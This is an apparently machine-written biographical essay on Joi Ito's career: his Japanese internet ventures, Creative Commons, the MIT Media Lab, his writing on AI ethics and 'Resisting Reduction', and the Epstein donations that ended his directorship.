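# Joi Ito's career: Japanese internet companies, the MIT Media Lab and Chiba Institute of Technology

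## Unfinished degrees, early internet companies and non-profit boards, to 2011

Joichi Ito, usually called Joi, is a Japanese entrepreneur and investor born in Kyoto in 1966. He directed the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology funded largely by corporate members, from 2011 until he resigned in 2019 over donations from the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In July 2023 he became president of Chiba Institute of Technology, a private university near Tokyo. He had come to MIT without a degree, after about twenty years of starting companies, investing in others and sitting on the boards of internet non-profits.

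### Schooling

By the time Ito was four, his family had settled in Michigan, where his father did research for Energy Conversion Devices, a company that developed batteries, semiconductors and solar cells. His mother joined the company as a secretary and rose to run its Japanese arm. The founder, Stanford Ovshinsky, was a self-taught inventor and labour activist who came to regard Ito almost as a son. Ovshinsky recalled in *The Ambassador from the Next Economy*, a 2006 profile in strategy+business, that he put Ito to work at 13 with scientists who needed help with their computers.

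At 14 Ito moved to Tokyo, where he later attended the American School in Japan and helped run its computer club. In *The Practice of Change*, his doctoral dissertation at Keio University, Ito (2018) described opening a discussion area on an American online service for each of his final-year courses at the school and learning the material by discussing it. Around 1983 he showed a club of Apple owners in Tokyo how to connect to computers abroad by telephone. Jeffrey Shapard, then an English teacher in the city, credits that evening with inspiring TWICS, one of Japan's first online services, which he and others opened in 1984. Japanese law still banned plugging modems into telephone lines, so their programmer built a device that answered calls through the handset. Ito joined as an adviser when he came home from college, and persuaded the team to license software instead of writing its own.

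Ito dropped out of university twice. Most accounts, including The Tech's *Joichi Ito named new Media Lab Director* (2011), give his subject at Tufts University as computer science, but MIT Technology Review's *Connection Central* (2012) gives it as electrical engineering. He hated it, left, and went back to work for Ovshinsky, who persuaded him to try again, this time in physics at the University of Chicago. He told strategy+business that he left Chicago because his teachers wanted him to memorise formulas rather than understand things intuitively. In Times Higher Education's *The new new thing*, he attributed both departures to the learning environment. In his dissertation, however, he wrote that his schools had not been particularly bad and that he was unusually poor at structured learning, pointing out that his sister Mizuko got straight A's and two doctorates.

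Online courses did suit Ito. In autumn 1985 the New School, a university in New York, offered courses for credit entirely online, about a decade before the web was in general use. He took two, one on artificial intelligence and life and one on propaganda taught by a former CIA officer. The students learned through written discussion with one another, and he still remembered some of the lessons thirty years later. He did not earn a degree from these courses, nor did he complete the doctorate in business administration that he was pursuing at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo in 2006.

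### The companies

After Chicago, Ito worked as a disc jockey, on film sets and in event promotion. He also opened a nightclub in Tokyo when he was "around 24", he told The Japan Times (*Joi Ito*, 2006). His internet career began in 1993 with a permanent internet line into his Tokyo apartment, which hardly anyone in Japan outside the universities had at the time. The line attracted programmers, several of them MIT graduates or former pupils of his high school, who tried out new software in the apartment and often stayed the night.

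Eccosys, which built websites and advised companies on using the internet, grew out of this group. Ito's sister, Mizuko Ito (2001), called it Japan's first web production company in *Joichi Ito*. Its own site, launched in 1994, was one of a handful in the country and sold music and pictures for an experimental digital currency. MIT News wrote in its 2011 announcement of his appointment that Ito "founded" Eccosys in 1994, but by his own account he and six colleagues formed a company in 1995 for work they were already doing. Their paying customers were mostly technology firms, such as IBM and Sun, that wanted to promote their products in Japan.

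Ito admits that he had minimal business skills at the time, so the group joined forces with From Garage, an advertising subcontractor run by Kaoru Hayashi that had been selling services for more than a decade. The combined business became Digital Garage, which built websites, handled online marketing and later nurtured start-ups. Ito was a co-founder, and *Joi Ito*, a page on Digital Garage's site, calls him "a founder". According to strategy+business, the company went public in 1999 and had split into twelve businesses by 2006, six of them publicly traded. It was the most durable venture he helped to start, and his ties to it lasted until 2026.

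The short biographies are least clear about the origins of PSINet Japan, which sold internet connections. It began in 1993 as Intercon International KK (IIKK), a joint venture of an American software firm. Shapard, who set it up, described its start in an appendix to Ito's dissertation. He, his wife and a classmate incorporated the company, obtained a licence from the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, and then lost their office, a former karaoke bar, in a quarrel between the owners. Ito found them a room and a spare bathroom next to his own office. They installed the router in the shower stall and ran a cable out of the window to Ito's office, giving him free internet access in return for the space. The first paying customer was TWICS.

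The American internet provider PSINet bought IIKK around the end of 1993. In 1996 PSINet's chief executive asked Ito to lead the Japanese subsidiary, which he did for about a year. He moved the staff into a proper office, sought press coverage and repaired neglected business relationships, then handed over to an engineer, Vince Gebes. The company later bought three other Japanese providers, including TWICS. When the American parent collapsed around 2000, another telecoms company absorbed the Japanese operation.

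The Japan Times lists PSINet Japan among the companies Ito founded, which is wrong on this evidence. MIT News says he "helped establish and later became CEO of" it, which is fair if providing a bathroom counts as helping to establish a company. The same sentence calls it Japan's first commercial internet service provider, as do the biographies on Digital Garage's site and on Edge, a website of essays by scientists and technologists. The wording of all three is so similar that they count as a single source. Japanese network engineers had incorporated a rival, Internet Initiative Japan (IIJ), in December 1992, months before IIKK existed, so IIKK was not the first company in the field. It may have had the first working commercial connection, as Shapard claims, but he dates the connection only to 1993 and warns that he is writing from memory, as a friend.

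Eccosys agreed with the founders of Yahoo!, then a young directory of websites, to run a Japanese version. Ito mentioned his enthusiasm for Yahoo! to Masayoshi Son, the head of the technology company SoftBank. Son invested in Yahoo! and obtained the Japanese rights as part of the deal, then asked Ito's team to build the site. Ito wanted half the business, but Son offered about one per cent, so Ito took cash instead. He has since written that he should have accepted the one per cent or never mentioned Yahoo! to Son.

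Infoseek, an American search engine, then approached Ito to launch its service in Japan. He built the local version, which made its money from advertising. Written Japanese has no spaces between words, so a search for the surname Yamamoto, whose two characters mean "mountain" and "root", could return pages about mountains. In 1996 the team added software that worked out where each word ended. Winning over advertisers was harder, because they were used to buying a fixed place for a fixed period, as in a magazine, and disliked banners that rotated on a page with a competitor's. Ito's team ran trials with the advertisers' trade association until its members accepted rotating banners, and then set up a sales company, the Digital Advertising Consortium, with several agencies. The American Infoseek bought the Japanese business, and Disney later bought Infoseek. In 2006 strategy+business ranked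 Infoseek Japan third among the country's portals.

Ito admitted to The Japan Times that he had by then made a habit of leaving the daily running of his companies just as business took off, because repetitive work bored him. Neoteny, the investment firm he set up in late 1999, was the exception, and it was the one that failed in its original form. The name is a biological term for keeping juvenile traits into adulthood. Two venture firms put in $20 million, and Ito rented space and hired forty people to support Japanese start-ups with advice and services. The market crashed almost immediately. He concluded that, even without the crash, a full-service incubator of that design would have cost more than the value it added to its companies. He tried to turn Neoteny into a consultancy, let nearly everyone go, and returned the remaining money to the investors.

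### Investments

Before Ito returned the investors' money, Neoteny had backed Six Apart, the American maker of the blogging program Movable Type. Afterwards he used what was left of Neoteny to build Six Apart's Japanese business. Ito had used Movable Type since 2001, translated it for Japan without being asked, and sent its two founders about $1,500, the largest donation they had received. The founders did not want venture capital when he first approached them. Ito usually became a heavy user of a company's product and made himself useful before asking to invest.

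By 2011, MIT News counted more than forty companies in which Ito had invested early, including the photo-sharing site Flickr, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and Twitter. The profiles give no figures for what he paid for his shares in these three or what he made on them, and the only signs are indirect. strategy+business wrote in 2006 that he invested when a few thousand dollars could still make a difference, and he said then that he could not live on the income from his investments. He backed Flickr alongside Reid Hoffman, who was then known for the payments company PayPal. Ito said that Digital Garage invested in Twitter in 2008, in addition to his personal investment. Digital Garage housed Twitter's Japanese operation and launched a version with advertising while the American site still had none.

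In 2009 Ito set up a fund that could use a Singapore government scheme to leverage small investments. For each $100,000 he put into a start-up based there, the government would lend it $600,000, in a loan that could convert into shares. If the company did well, he could buy the loan from the government at cost and keep the gain. The fund succeeded, but through companies that had not used the scheme.

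### "Emergent Democracy"

Ito also developed a political theory through blogging. In 2003 he organized a conference call of bloggers, drafted an essay called "Emergent Democracy" and revised it with their comments. Ross Mayfield, a software entrepreneur in the group, had coined the phrase.

Ito's argument starts from the premise that democracy depends on open competition between ideas, which requires free debate and citizens who can criticise the powerful without fear. Direct rule by the people has seemed impossible in a large state because public questions are too many and too complicated for everyone to master. The standard remedy is to elect representatives, but organised minorities with money or motivated followers gain undue influence over them, and large corporations own the mass media in which the debate takes place. Ito then turned to emergence, in which many simple parts produce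 complex order with no one in charge. An ant colony, for example, can solve problems even though no ant understands the colony. Citizens who write, link to one another and pass on what they find important might likewise deal with a complicated issue that no single citizen fully understands. Leaders in such a system would look after the process and carry its conclusions to others.

His best example was Trent Lott, a leading Republican in the US Senate who made racist remarks at a colleague's hundredth birthday party in 2002. The national media covered the remarks briefly and moved on, but bloggers kept digging up Lott's past statements until the newspapers returned to the story. The case shows that blogs could correct the press's choice of what to cover, but not that they could settle policy questions on which people's interests conflict, which is the harder part of a legislature's work. The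 essay suggests that they might but doesn't explain how. Ito also acknowledged that the same tools might strengthen terrorists or totalitarian regimes.

Clay Shirky, a writer on the internet who had joined the first call, challenged the hopes of early bloggers in general, arguing that links and readers follow a power law, so a few sites get most of the attention. Ito later agreed that Shirky had been right in many ways. In 2018 he called his own essay "overly optimistic". He thought it had anticipated the decline of the mainstream media and movements like the Arab Spring, but he had not foreseen that the revolutionaries would be unable to rebuild their countries, that platforms such as Facebook would centralise the conversation, or that trolling and hate speech would be so hard to contain. He had had some warning of this last problem in 1995, when he asked a member of a mailing list on his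 own server to be more civil and the members replied that the list was a public space and his opinion did not matter.

### The non-profit boards

Ito followed the essay with practical work, advising Howard Dean's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination on its online strategy. As his interest in electoral politics faded, he put his effort into organizations that set common rules for the internet.

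In December 2004 Ito began a three-year term on the board of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. His writing about those years concerns procedure more than any particular decision. The board sat through hours of open-microphone sessions at which anyone could object. He noted that objectors were eventually persuaded or got so tired that they went along, and afterwards they could not complain that nobody had heard them. The board voted only when this process failed.

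Ito sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative from 2005 to 2007. The organisation decides which software licences count as "open source", meaning that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. Its success created a problem, because companies kept writing their own licences that differed from existing ones by a clause, and programmers often could not lawfully combine code under two of them. Ito and his colleagues worked to persuade companies to give up these "vanity" licences. Intel, for instance, gave up one that was nearly identical to the widely used BSD licence except for a passage on export law. Ito also sat on the board of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, from 2005 to 2016, though he has written little about what he did there. He used Mozilla's licence as another example of the same problem. It sent disputes to courts in one Californian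 county, and other companies substituted their own, which produced incompatible near-copies.

Of the non-profits he worked with, Ito did the most at Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences that authors use to let others reuse their work. It grew out of a lawsuit, *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, in which the law professor Lawrence Lessig challenged a twenty-year extension of American copyright and lost. Ito was already a board member when he succeeded Lessig as chairman in December 2006, and he served as chief executive from April 2008 to March 2011.

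Suppose a teacher wants to adapt a Wikipedia article for a textbook that she will sell. Under ordinary copyright, she would need permission from the people who wrote it. Wikipedia's licence, called Attribution-ShareAlike, gives permission in advance if she credits the source and releases her version under the same licence, so that others can reuse it. Authors can choose other terms, such as "NonCommercial", which would stop her selling the book, or "NoDerivatives", which would stop her changing the text. Each licence exists as a contract for lawyers, a plain summary for everyone else, and code that lets software find reusable material.

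The share-alike condition can stop people from combining works released under two licences, even if the licences have the same purpose and almost the same wording. This happens when each licence requires adaptations to carry that licence and no other. Wikipedia had this problem until 2009 because it started with a licence designed for software manuals. Creative Commons negotiated a temporary change to that licence with its publisher, the Free Software Foundation, and Wikipedia's contributors voted to switch to a Creative Commons licence. Ito's side lost a similar argument over OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers build. The project moved from a Creative Commons licence to one that dealt with a European right over databases, and people could no longer freely combine its data with Wikipedia's text.

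As chief executive, Ito also brought the organisation's education, science and international projects, each with its own leader and funders, under one management. In the same period Creative Commons released CC0, which lets authors give up their rights as far as each country's law allows. Ito tried to get US government agencies to do something similar. The government claims no copyright in its employees' work at home but asserts it abroad, and the office that manages federal property told him that agencies had no power to give those rights away. Introducing Ito as the Media Lab's new director, MIT News credited him with a key role in expanding Creative Commons' funding and reach, and reported affiliates in more than 70 countries and over 500 million works by 2011. That account came from his new employer, and the growth had begun before he took charge of Creative Commons.

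### Safecast

In March 2011, the month Ito's term as chief executive ended, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. People in the region could get little reliable local radiation data, so Ito, Sean Bonner and Pieter Franken founded Safecast to collect it. The group designed the bGeigie, a cheap mobile Geiger counter with a GPS receiver. It records radiation levels and locations as a volunteer travels, and the volunteer then uploads the readings to a public map. This was similar to what Ito had hoped for from blogs, with many people each contributing a fragment, but the task was easier because a second volunteer could check a reading by measuring the same street. The readings grew into the world's largest open dataset of background radiation.

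## Directing the MIT Media Lab and writing about AI, 2011–2019

### The appointment

In November 2010 Ito was at a conference in Oxford when Megan Smith, an old friend, asked whether he would like to direct the MIT Media Lab. She was exchanging emails about the vacancy with Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder. Ito (2011) wrote on his blog that he said yes at once. He first spoke to Negroponte over a failing phone connection from an island off Los Angeles, between dives on a search-and-recovery course. A day of meetings at the lab some months later made him sure he wanted the job.

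MIT's search committee worked for nine months and considered 250 candidates. Pattie Maes, a professor on the committee, said in Xconomy's *Joi Ito Will Put MIT Media Lab Back on World Stage* (2011) that plenty of the faculty already thought about academic relevance, and that the new director's job would be to focus on relevance to everyone else. Negroponte told Markoff (2011), in *M.I.T. Media Lab Names a New Director*, that fundraising was the highest priority, because funding had been tight since 2002 and the last recession had made it tighter.

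Maes said that Ito's lack of a degree was "definitely not an issue". Negroponte said in Times Higher Education that December that hiring someone without one was deliberate, because the lab had become too academic. The two accounts are consistent if Negroponte was speaking for himself and not for the committee.

Much of the early praise came from people who knew Ito, such as Lessig. Larry Smarr, who ran a comparable laboratory in California, called the choice "radical, but brilliant" in April. By December he was more guarded. He thought the lab had declined since Negroponte's day and might need a high-risk appointment, but he worried that an entrepreneur would struggle in the public sector. Ito (2018) later wrote on his blog that some people at MIT came to see his lack of a degree as a badge of honour, though he was sure not everyone did.

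### How the lab paid for its research

Negroponte and Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT, set up the Media Lab in 1985. At the start, about 80 per cent of its money came from companies, many of them Japanese electronics firms, while MIT as a whole got about 80 per cent of its money from government. The lab's funding also worked differently from that of most university laboratories, where a professor proposes a project, a funder pays for it, and the professor delivers the promised work.

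Under Ito, companies joined the Media Lab by paying an annual fee, normally $250,000 or more. The lab had about 90 member companies by the end of his term. All members' fees went into a single fund, which Ito divided among about 25 research groups, each made up of a faculty member and students. The groups could spend their shares on almost anything. Most researchers therefore did not need to write grant proposals for their core work. Members could pay extra to support projects that interested them, and some groups also held government grants.

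In return, members could use anything the lab patented while they were members without paying royalties, and non-members could not use it for at least two years. Members could also visit, attend two large meetings a year, see prototypes early and recruit students. A leaflet the lab printed in 2016 gives the example of a sensing system built for the magicians Penn and Teller, which became the basis of a safety device for baby seats in cars. Because every member had the same rights, rivals such as LG and Samsung could attend the same meetings, and research groups could work together without first settling who owned what.

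Members could not use their fees to choose the research or buy exclusive rights to its results. The lab had bent the first rule under Ito's predecessor, Frank Moss. Bank of America committed at least $15 million to a centre on the future of banking and, according to Xconomy's *The Bank of America Deal*, got more say over the research questions than earlier sponsors had. Ito thought the lab had drifted towards commercial work under Moss. One of his first acts was to rename the "sponsors" as "members", to show that they were colleagues, not bosses.

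In his dissertation, Ito put the lab's total budget at about $75 million, most of it from members. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that the average member spent "well over" $300,000 a year, since ninety members paying $300,000 would bring in $27 million. To supply even half the budget, they would have had to pay nearly $420,000 each on average. Some did pay several times the minimum, so he may have been right, but the pool he shared out was certainly smaller than $75 million.

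### What Ito changed

The reform the lab needed most from Ito was probably to its accounting. For years it had counted all the income from a three-year contract in the year the company signed, which made it look much richer than it was and led to layoffs in 2001. When the surplus from Ito's first year vanished, he found that MIT's accounts still held an obscure liability of millions of dollars against the lab. He brought in Barak Berkowitz, a colleague from earlier companies, who rebuilt the accounts with MIT's finance office. They never traced the liability, and MIT agreed to start again from zero.

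He also raised the basic fee, which had been $200,000 for fifteen years. The lab explained the increase badly and lost a significant number of members, though it soon replaced them. The annual budget grew from about $35 million when he arrived to over $60 million in 2016 and about $75 million in 2018. Ito credited the growth partly to strong financial markets. He also sought gifts from individuals, including Jeffrey Epstein, and his directorship ended in 2019 because of Epstein's donations.

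Women had made up about a fifth of the lab's students for as far back as anyone could trace. Former students told Ito that they did not recommend the lab to women because it did not feel safe. He made little progress on diversity until he hired a director of diversity, Monica Orta, who worked first on conduct at the lab and then on recruitment. By 2018 nearly half of the incoming students were women, but racial diversity had improved only slightly.

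In their 2016 book *Whiplash*, Ito and the journalist Jeff Howe set out nine principles for working in a fast-changing world. Ito's dissertation adds a tenth, "learning over education". "Pull over push" means drawing in people and materials as a project needs them, instead of stockpiling them and giving orders from the centre. "Compasses over maps" means agreeing on a direction and leaving the route open, because a detailed plan soon goes out of date.

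The argument for "risk over safety" is that preventing failure can cost much more than accepting the risk of it. In the early 1990s, Ito's group ran a magazine site for the newspaper Asahi Shimbun from a server in his bathroom. When its fan failed, they took turns blowing on the hard disk until someone found a replacement. They spent a couple of thousand dollars, while a telephone company would have spent millions on equipment that never failed. This reasoning holds when failure does little harm, as with a magazine site. It is much weaker for a medical device or a court's decision about bail, and Ito argued for caution when he later wrote about algorithms in courts.

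Ito also added several ventures to the lab. The Digital Currency Initiative, begun in 2015, researched Bitcoin and similar systems and paid some of the programmers who maintained Bitcoin's main software. The E14 Fund, named after one of the lab's buildings, started in 2013 to back companies founded by the lab's graduates and raised its first seed fund in 2017. With MIT Press, Ito founded the Journal of Design and Science, an online publication for research that fits in no existing discipline, which he called "antidisciplinary". He founded it because he thought narrow technical vocabularies isolated scientists in their own fields, according to *MIT Media Lab & Design*, a notice of the launch.

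### The AI fund and the course

In October 2016 Wired published a conversation about AI between Ito and President Barack Obama. Ito complained that many people building AI expected machines to sort out politics and society for them, and said the real question was how to build society's values into the machines.

Three months later he helped to launch the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund to pay for research on such questions. GeekWire listed contributions of $10 million each from Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, $5 million from the Knight Foundation, and $1 million each from the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta. These add up to $27 million, but Ito and an evaluation for the Knight Foundation (2022) both give $26 million. The evaluation leaves Pallotta off its list of donors, which may explain the difference.

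The Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, were the fund's "anchor institutions", and Ito wrote that they received the largest portion of the money. The first round, in 2017, gave $7.6 million to these two and seven smaller organisations. The MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT* says only that the split was unequal. Ito was one of the fund's principals, according to the Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, so he helped to direct a fund whose main beneficiaries included his own laboratory. The donors had set up this arrangement, and it was public.

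In 2018 Ito and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, taught a course on the ethics and governance of AI to students from both universities. They wanted engineers to learn some law and social science, and the other students to learn some engineering. Several engineering students went on to fellowships at the Berkman Klein Center or places at Harvard Law School. In surveys, students who already knew a subject said parts of the teaching felt shallow, because it had to be accessible to students from every discipline.

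The fund also supported Ito's research with Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Madars Virza on risk scores in criminal courts. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and judges use them when deciding whom to release before trial. Ito's group thought most critics had focused too narrowly on whether the scores were biased. Some defendants flee, but many more miss court because they lack transport, childcare or control over their working hours. Scoring groups all of these cases together as "failure to appear", which can justify locking the defendants up. Research into why defendants miss court might suggest a way to get them there. The group sent its objections to the Massachusetts legislature in two letters.

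### Ochigame's criticism

Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student who worked in Ito's AI ethics group for fourteen months, came to believe that the field Ito was helping to build served the companies it should have restrained. Ochigame left in August 2019, just after Ito's first apology over Epstein, and published the argument in The Intercept that December as *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*.

A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments such as tests for bias, or restrict or ban its use. Ochigame argued that technology companies can accept voluntary principles and modest adjustments but not bans, and that talk of "ethical AI" keeps the debate on the options they can accept. In 2019, for instance, San Francisco and several other cities banned their own use of facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that required testing.

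The article's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded in 2016 and the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 the partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California law that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of risk scores. The draft listed minimum requirements for using the scores responsibly. Ochigame and three colleagues, whose own research had led them to oppose the scores altogether, told Ito that the draft presented the scores as a technical problem that better data could fix. They urged him to leave the partnership.

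Ito agreed with much of this. He wrote to David Siegel, a hedge fund manager he saw as a potential donor, that the partnership would "water down stuff we try to say". In another message he used the term "white washing", though he added that one of the partnership's founders had meant it to be more substantive. The lab stayed in the partnership, and the final statement did add that many experts think no one should be detained on a score alone without an individual hearing.

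Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, so these private messages are the closest thing to a reply. They support Ochigame's account of the episode. Ito saw the problem, told a rich acquaintance about it, and kept the lab's name on the group. There is less evidence for the wider claim that corporate lobbying created the field of AI ethics. Most of the fund's money came from two technology investors, not from companies, although Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Ochigame also conceded that some of the research was useful, and the fund had paid for the work on risk scores that the partnership diluted. Scholars have still taken the argument seriously, and *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) reprinted the article.

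### "Resisting Reduction"

Ito's fullest statement about AI from these years was *Resisting Reduction* (2017), a manifesto against the singularity, the idea that accelerating technology, above all self-improving AI, will soon pass beyond human control or understanding. It grew out of a reading group in which the literary agent John Brockman had invited him to discuss Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback.

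Ito uses "reduction" to mean describing something complicated in a few simple terms and then managing it as if nothing else mattered. Schools did this when they based their teaching on the psychologist B. F. Skinner's theory of reward and repetition, which works only for a narrow range of learning. Eugenicists did the same with heredity. Ito accepts that science has to simplify, but he objects when people forget that they have simplified. He thinks people in modern economies forget this when they measure almost everything in money.

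He contrasts this with an ecosystem. Living things trade in many "currencies", such as glucose and oxygen, and each is useful only to certain processes. One organism's waste feeds another, and there is no master currency to pile up. Feedback therefore checks growth. Ito compares a company that pursues only growth to a cancer cell, which keeps dividing when a healthy cell would stop. The ecosystem comparison makes nature look somewhat gentler than it is, because ecosystems also regulate themselves through famine and extinction. Ito himself mentions that a pandemic can wipe out a species before it burns out.

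Ito takes from Wiener the idea that an organisation can itself be a machine that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", and the distinction between believing that progress happens and believing that it is good. He thinks Wiener's early cybernetics still assumed an engineer who stands outside a system and steers it. Nobody can stand outside problems such as climate change and poverty, because the people trying to solve them are part of the cause. He concludes that designers should aim for "humility over control".

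Ito thinks belief in the singularity resembles a religion because it promises an escape from ageing and a day of judgement "when all curves go vertical", and because believers extrapolate trends where they lack evidence. He thinks their success with computers has persuaded them that computers can master everything else, and that in Silicon Valley their wealth protects them from contradiction. He had felt the attraction himself in his early twenties, when he was a protégé of the psychedelic campaigner Timothy Leary and dreamed of uploading his brain to a network. The comparison with religion helps explain why people hold the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false.

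Ito proposes the term "extended intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", taking it from an essay he had written with his colleague Kevin Slavin in 2016. The usual term suggests a separate mind that might rival ours. He and Slavin argued that intelligence has always been spread across many people and their tools, and that a new machine adds to this network. On this view, people should design and judge the whole system of people and machines. The work on bail reflects this view, since an accurate score can still make a court system worse.

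Much of the manifesto concerns values that nothing machines do could refute: people should not be cogs, flourishing matters more than growth, and more than enough is too much. Several of its claims about what machines can do look less convincing now. Ito expected growth in AI to follow an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off. The evaluation group METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Believers in the singularity had predicted this feedback loop. Growth may yet level off, and Ito rightly pointed out that the start of an S-curve looks exponential. But he never said when growth would slow, so the evidence neither supports nor refutes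 his prediction.

He also wrote that more computation makes us only "more computationally powerful", not more intelligent. This is hard to defend now unless "intelligent" means something like wise, which makes it a claim about values again. In November 2026 three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, published a solution to a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They checked, simplified and explained the solution.

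The same case weakens Ito and Slavin's favourite example, that teams of people and computers beat the best chess computers playing alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. People and machines still form one system, but the essay gives no reason to expect the human share of the thinking to stay large. Ito's argument is stronger for problems that have no agreed measure of success, such as poverty, because METR's estimate and the network proof both concern tasks with checkable answers.

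Boing Boing (2017) praised the November version of the manifesto as a major advance on the October draft, and the third issue of the Journal of Design and Science carried responses by Negroponte, the writer Stewart Brand and others. MIT Press then planned a book of essays, and a bookseller's listing for *Resisting Reduction* (Ito, 2020) names Ito as its editor. The book came out in 2021 as *Against Reduction*, by Noelani Arista, Sasha Costanza-Chock and eight others, with Ito's manifesto as an appendix. The publisher's description contains a fair objection to the original title, that people need to simplify to understand anything complicated and the skill lies in knowing when.

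### The Keio doctorate

Ito put most of the manifesto into his dissertation. Jun Murai, a pioneer of the Japanese internet and a dean at Keio University, had long pressed him to take a doctorate there. In June 2010, before the Media Lab approached Ito, Keio confirmed that it could award one to someone with no earlier degree. When Ito became director, Negroponte advised him against getting a doctorate because he thought Ito was more interesting without one. By 2018 Ito was supervising doctoral students and felt that he ought to "try the product", and this time Negroponte agreed.

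Keio awarded him a "thesis PhD", a type of degree that is rare in the United States. The candidate writes up work already done and defends its academic value, rather than enrolling for years of new research. Murai led a committee of five that included Zittrain, who was also Ito's partner in the AI fund and the course. Ito defended the dissertation in public on 6 June 2018, rewrote it, passed a closed examination on 21 June, and submitted the final version on 20 July. Ten days later, the faculty voted to award the degree.

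In *The Practice of Change*, Ito asks how anyone can intervene effectively in complex systems that adapt to the intervention. He argues that the tools of industrial growth solved earlier problems, such as many infectious diseases, but helped cause newer ones, such as obesity and climate change, so using more of those tools will not help. He draws on Donella Meadows, a systems researcher who ranked twelve places to intervene in a system. She put taxes and standards near the bottom and a system's goals near the top, below only the beliefs that produce the goals and the power to step outside those beliefs.

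Ito illustrates this with the board game Monopoly. Elizabeth Magie patented its ancestor, The Landlord's Game, in 1904 to teach children how rents enrich owners and ruin tenants. Parker Brothers later kept most of the rules but changed the goal to bankrupting one's friends. The story shows how much a goal matters, but a publisher can change a game's goal by printing new instructions, and no one can change an economy's goal that way. Ito answers that communities, music and art shift what people value, as the hippie movement did for a time. He admits that the wider culture later returned to consumption, and he does not explain why a second attempt would last.

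The dissertation is more convincing on organisations. Ito argues that the internet succeeded because its designers built it in layers connected by shared rules, so that one group could replace or improve a layer without anyone's permission. He wants to break up other large, rigid systems, such as health care, in the same way. Much of his evidence comes from organisations he had helped run, so he can give details an outsider would lack, but he is also judging his own work. He acknowledged that specialists in each field knew more than he did, and wrote on his blog after the vote that he did not yet consider himself a "serious academic".

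## The Epstein donations, the resignation and the inquiries

Jeffrey Epstein was an American financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and procuring a minor for prostitution, and served 13 months in jail. Ito met him in 2013 and was still trying to raise money from him in 2018. Most of the evidence comes from an inquiry that MIT commissioned from the law firm Goodwin Procter in September 2019. The firm's lawyers interviewed 59 people, collected more than 610,000 emails and documents, and set out their findings in Braceras, Chunias and Martin's *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2020).

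### How the money came in

Linda Stone, a former member of the lab's advisory council, introduced the two men in February 2013 at a TED conference in California. Several witnesses told the lawyers that the organisers had barred Epstein, so he met people in hallways and hotel lobbies. Ito looked him up online and asked his staff to check MIT's donor records. One staff member replied with Epstein's Wikipedia entry and a warning that he "might not be an individual the Lab should work with". According to the entry, at least 40 girls had come forward with similar stories about massages at his Florida mansion, some alleging assault, and prosecutors had thought the evidence weak.

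Ito sent the link to Negroponte and wrote that Epstein had "a tainted past, but Linda assures me that he's awesome". Negroponte answered that he knew Epstein well and would take money from Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, so he saw no reason not to take it from Epstein. Ito told the lawyers that he had also consulted members of the advisory council, technology billionaires and a well-known Harvard law professor, and that the people who vouched for Epstein had largely convinced him. By July, Ito had talked to Epstein for about 30 hours.

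In May 2013 Epstein sent the lab an unsolicited $100,000 for Ito to spend as he liked. MIT's fundraising staff noticed the name, and their vice president, Jeffrey Newton, was ready to return the money. Ito wrote to Newton that it mattered less than "what happens if he is interested in a much larger gift", and the two men met on 24 June. Newton recalled Ito suggesting that Epstein could swap donations with someone else's foundation, which would hide where the money came from.

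Newton then discussed the gift with Gregory Morgan, MIT's general counsel, and Israel Ruiz, its treasurer. All three knew that Epstein had a criminal record for sex offences. They agreed to keep the gift and to accept others if they were relatively small and unrestricted, meaning that the donor did not dictate their use, and if MIT recorded them as anonymous and Epstein did not publicise them.

None of these conditions was followed closely. Epstein's websites advertised his support for MIT, and his foundation issued press releases claiming credit for MIT projects he had not funded. Most of his later gifts supported two particular researchers, so they are hard to call "unrestricted". Ruiz also interpreted "small" loosely, telling Ito in December 2014 that gifts under $10 million would be acceptable. In 2017 he and Morgan put the limit at $5 million a year.

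Ito and his staff had pointed to Harvard's acceptance of Epstein's money as a reason for MIT to take it too. In November 2013 Stone told Ito that Harvard would not let one of its professors accept money from Epstein. The lawyers found no evidence that Ito told anyone at MIT about this.

### The sums

Epstein gave MIT $850,000 in ten donations, all but one of them after his conviction.

| Purpose | Date | Amount |
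|---|---|---|
| Research by Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at the Media Lab | 2002 | $100,000 |
| Research by Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering | 2012 and 2017 | $225,000 |
| Media Lab, at Ito's discretion | 2013 | $100,000 |
| Media Lab, for the AI researcher Joscha Bach | 2013–2014 | $300,000 |
| Media Lab, for the designer Neri Oxman | 2015 and 2017 | $125,000 |
| **Total** | | **$850,000** |

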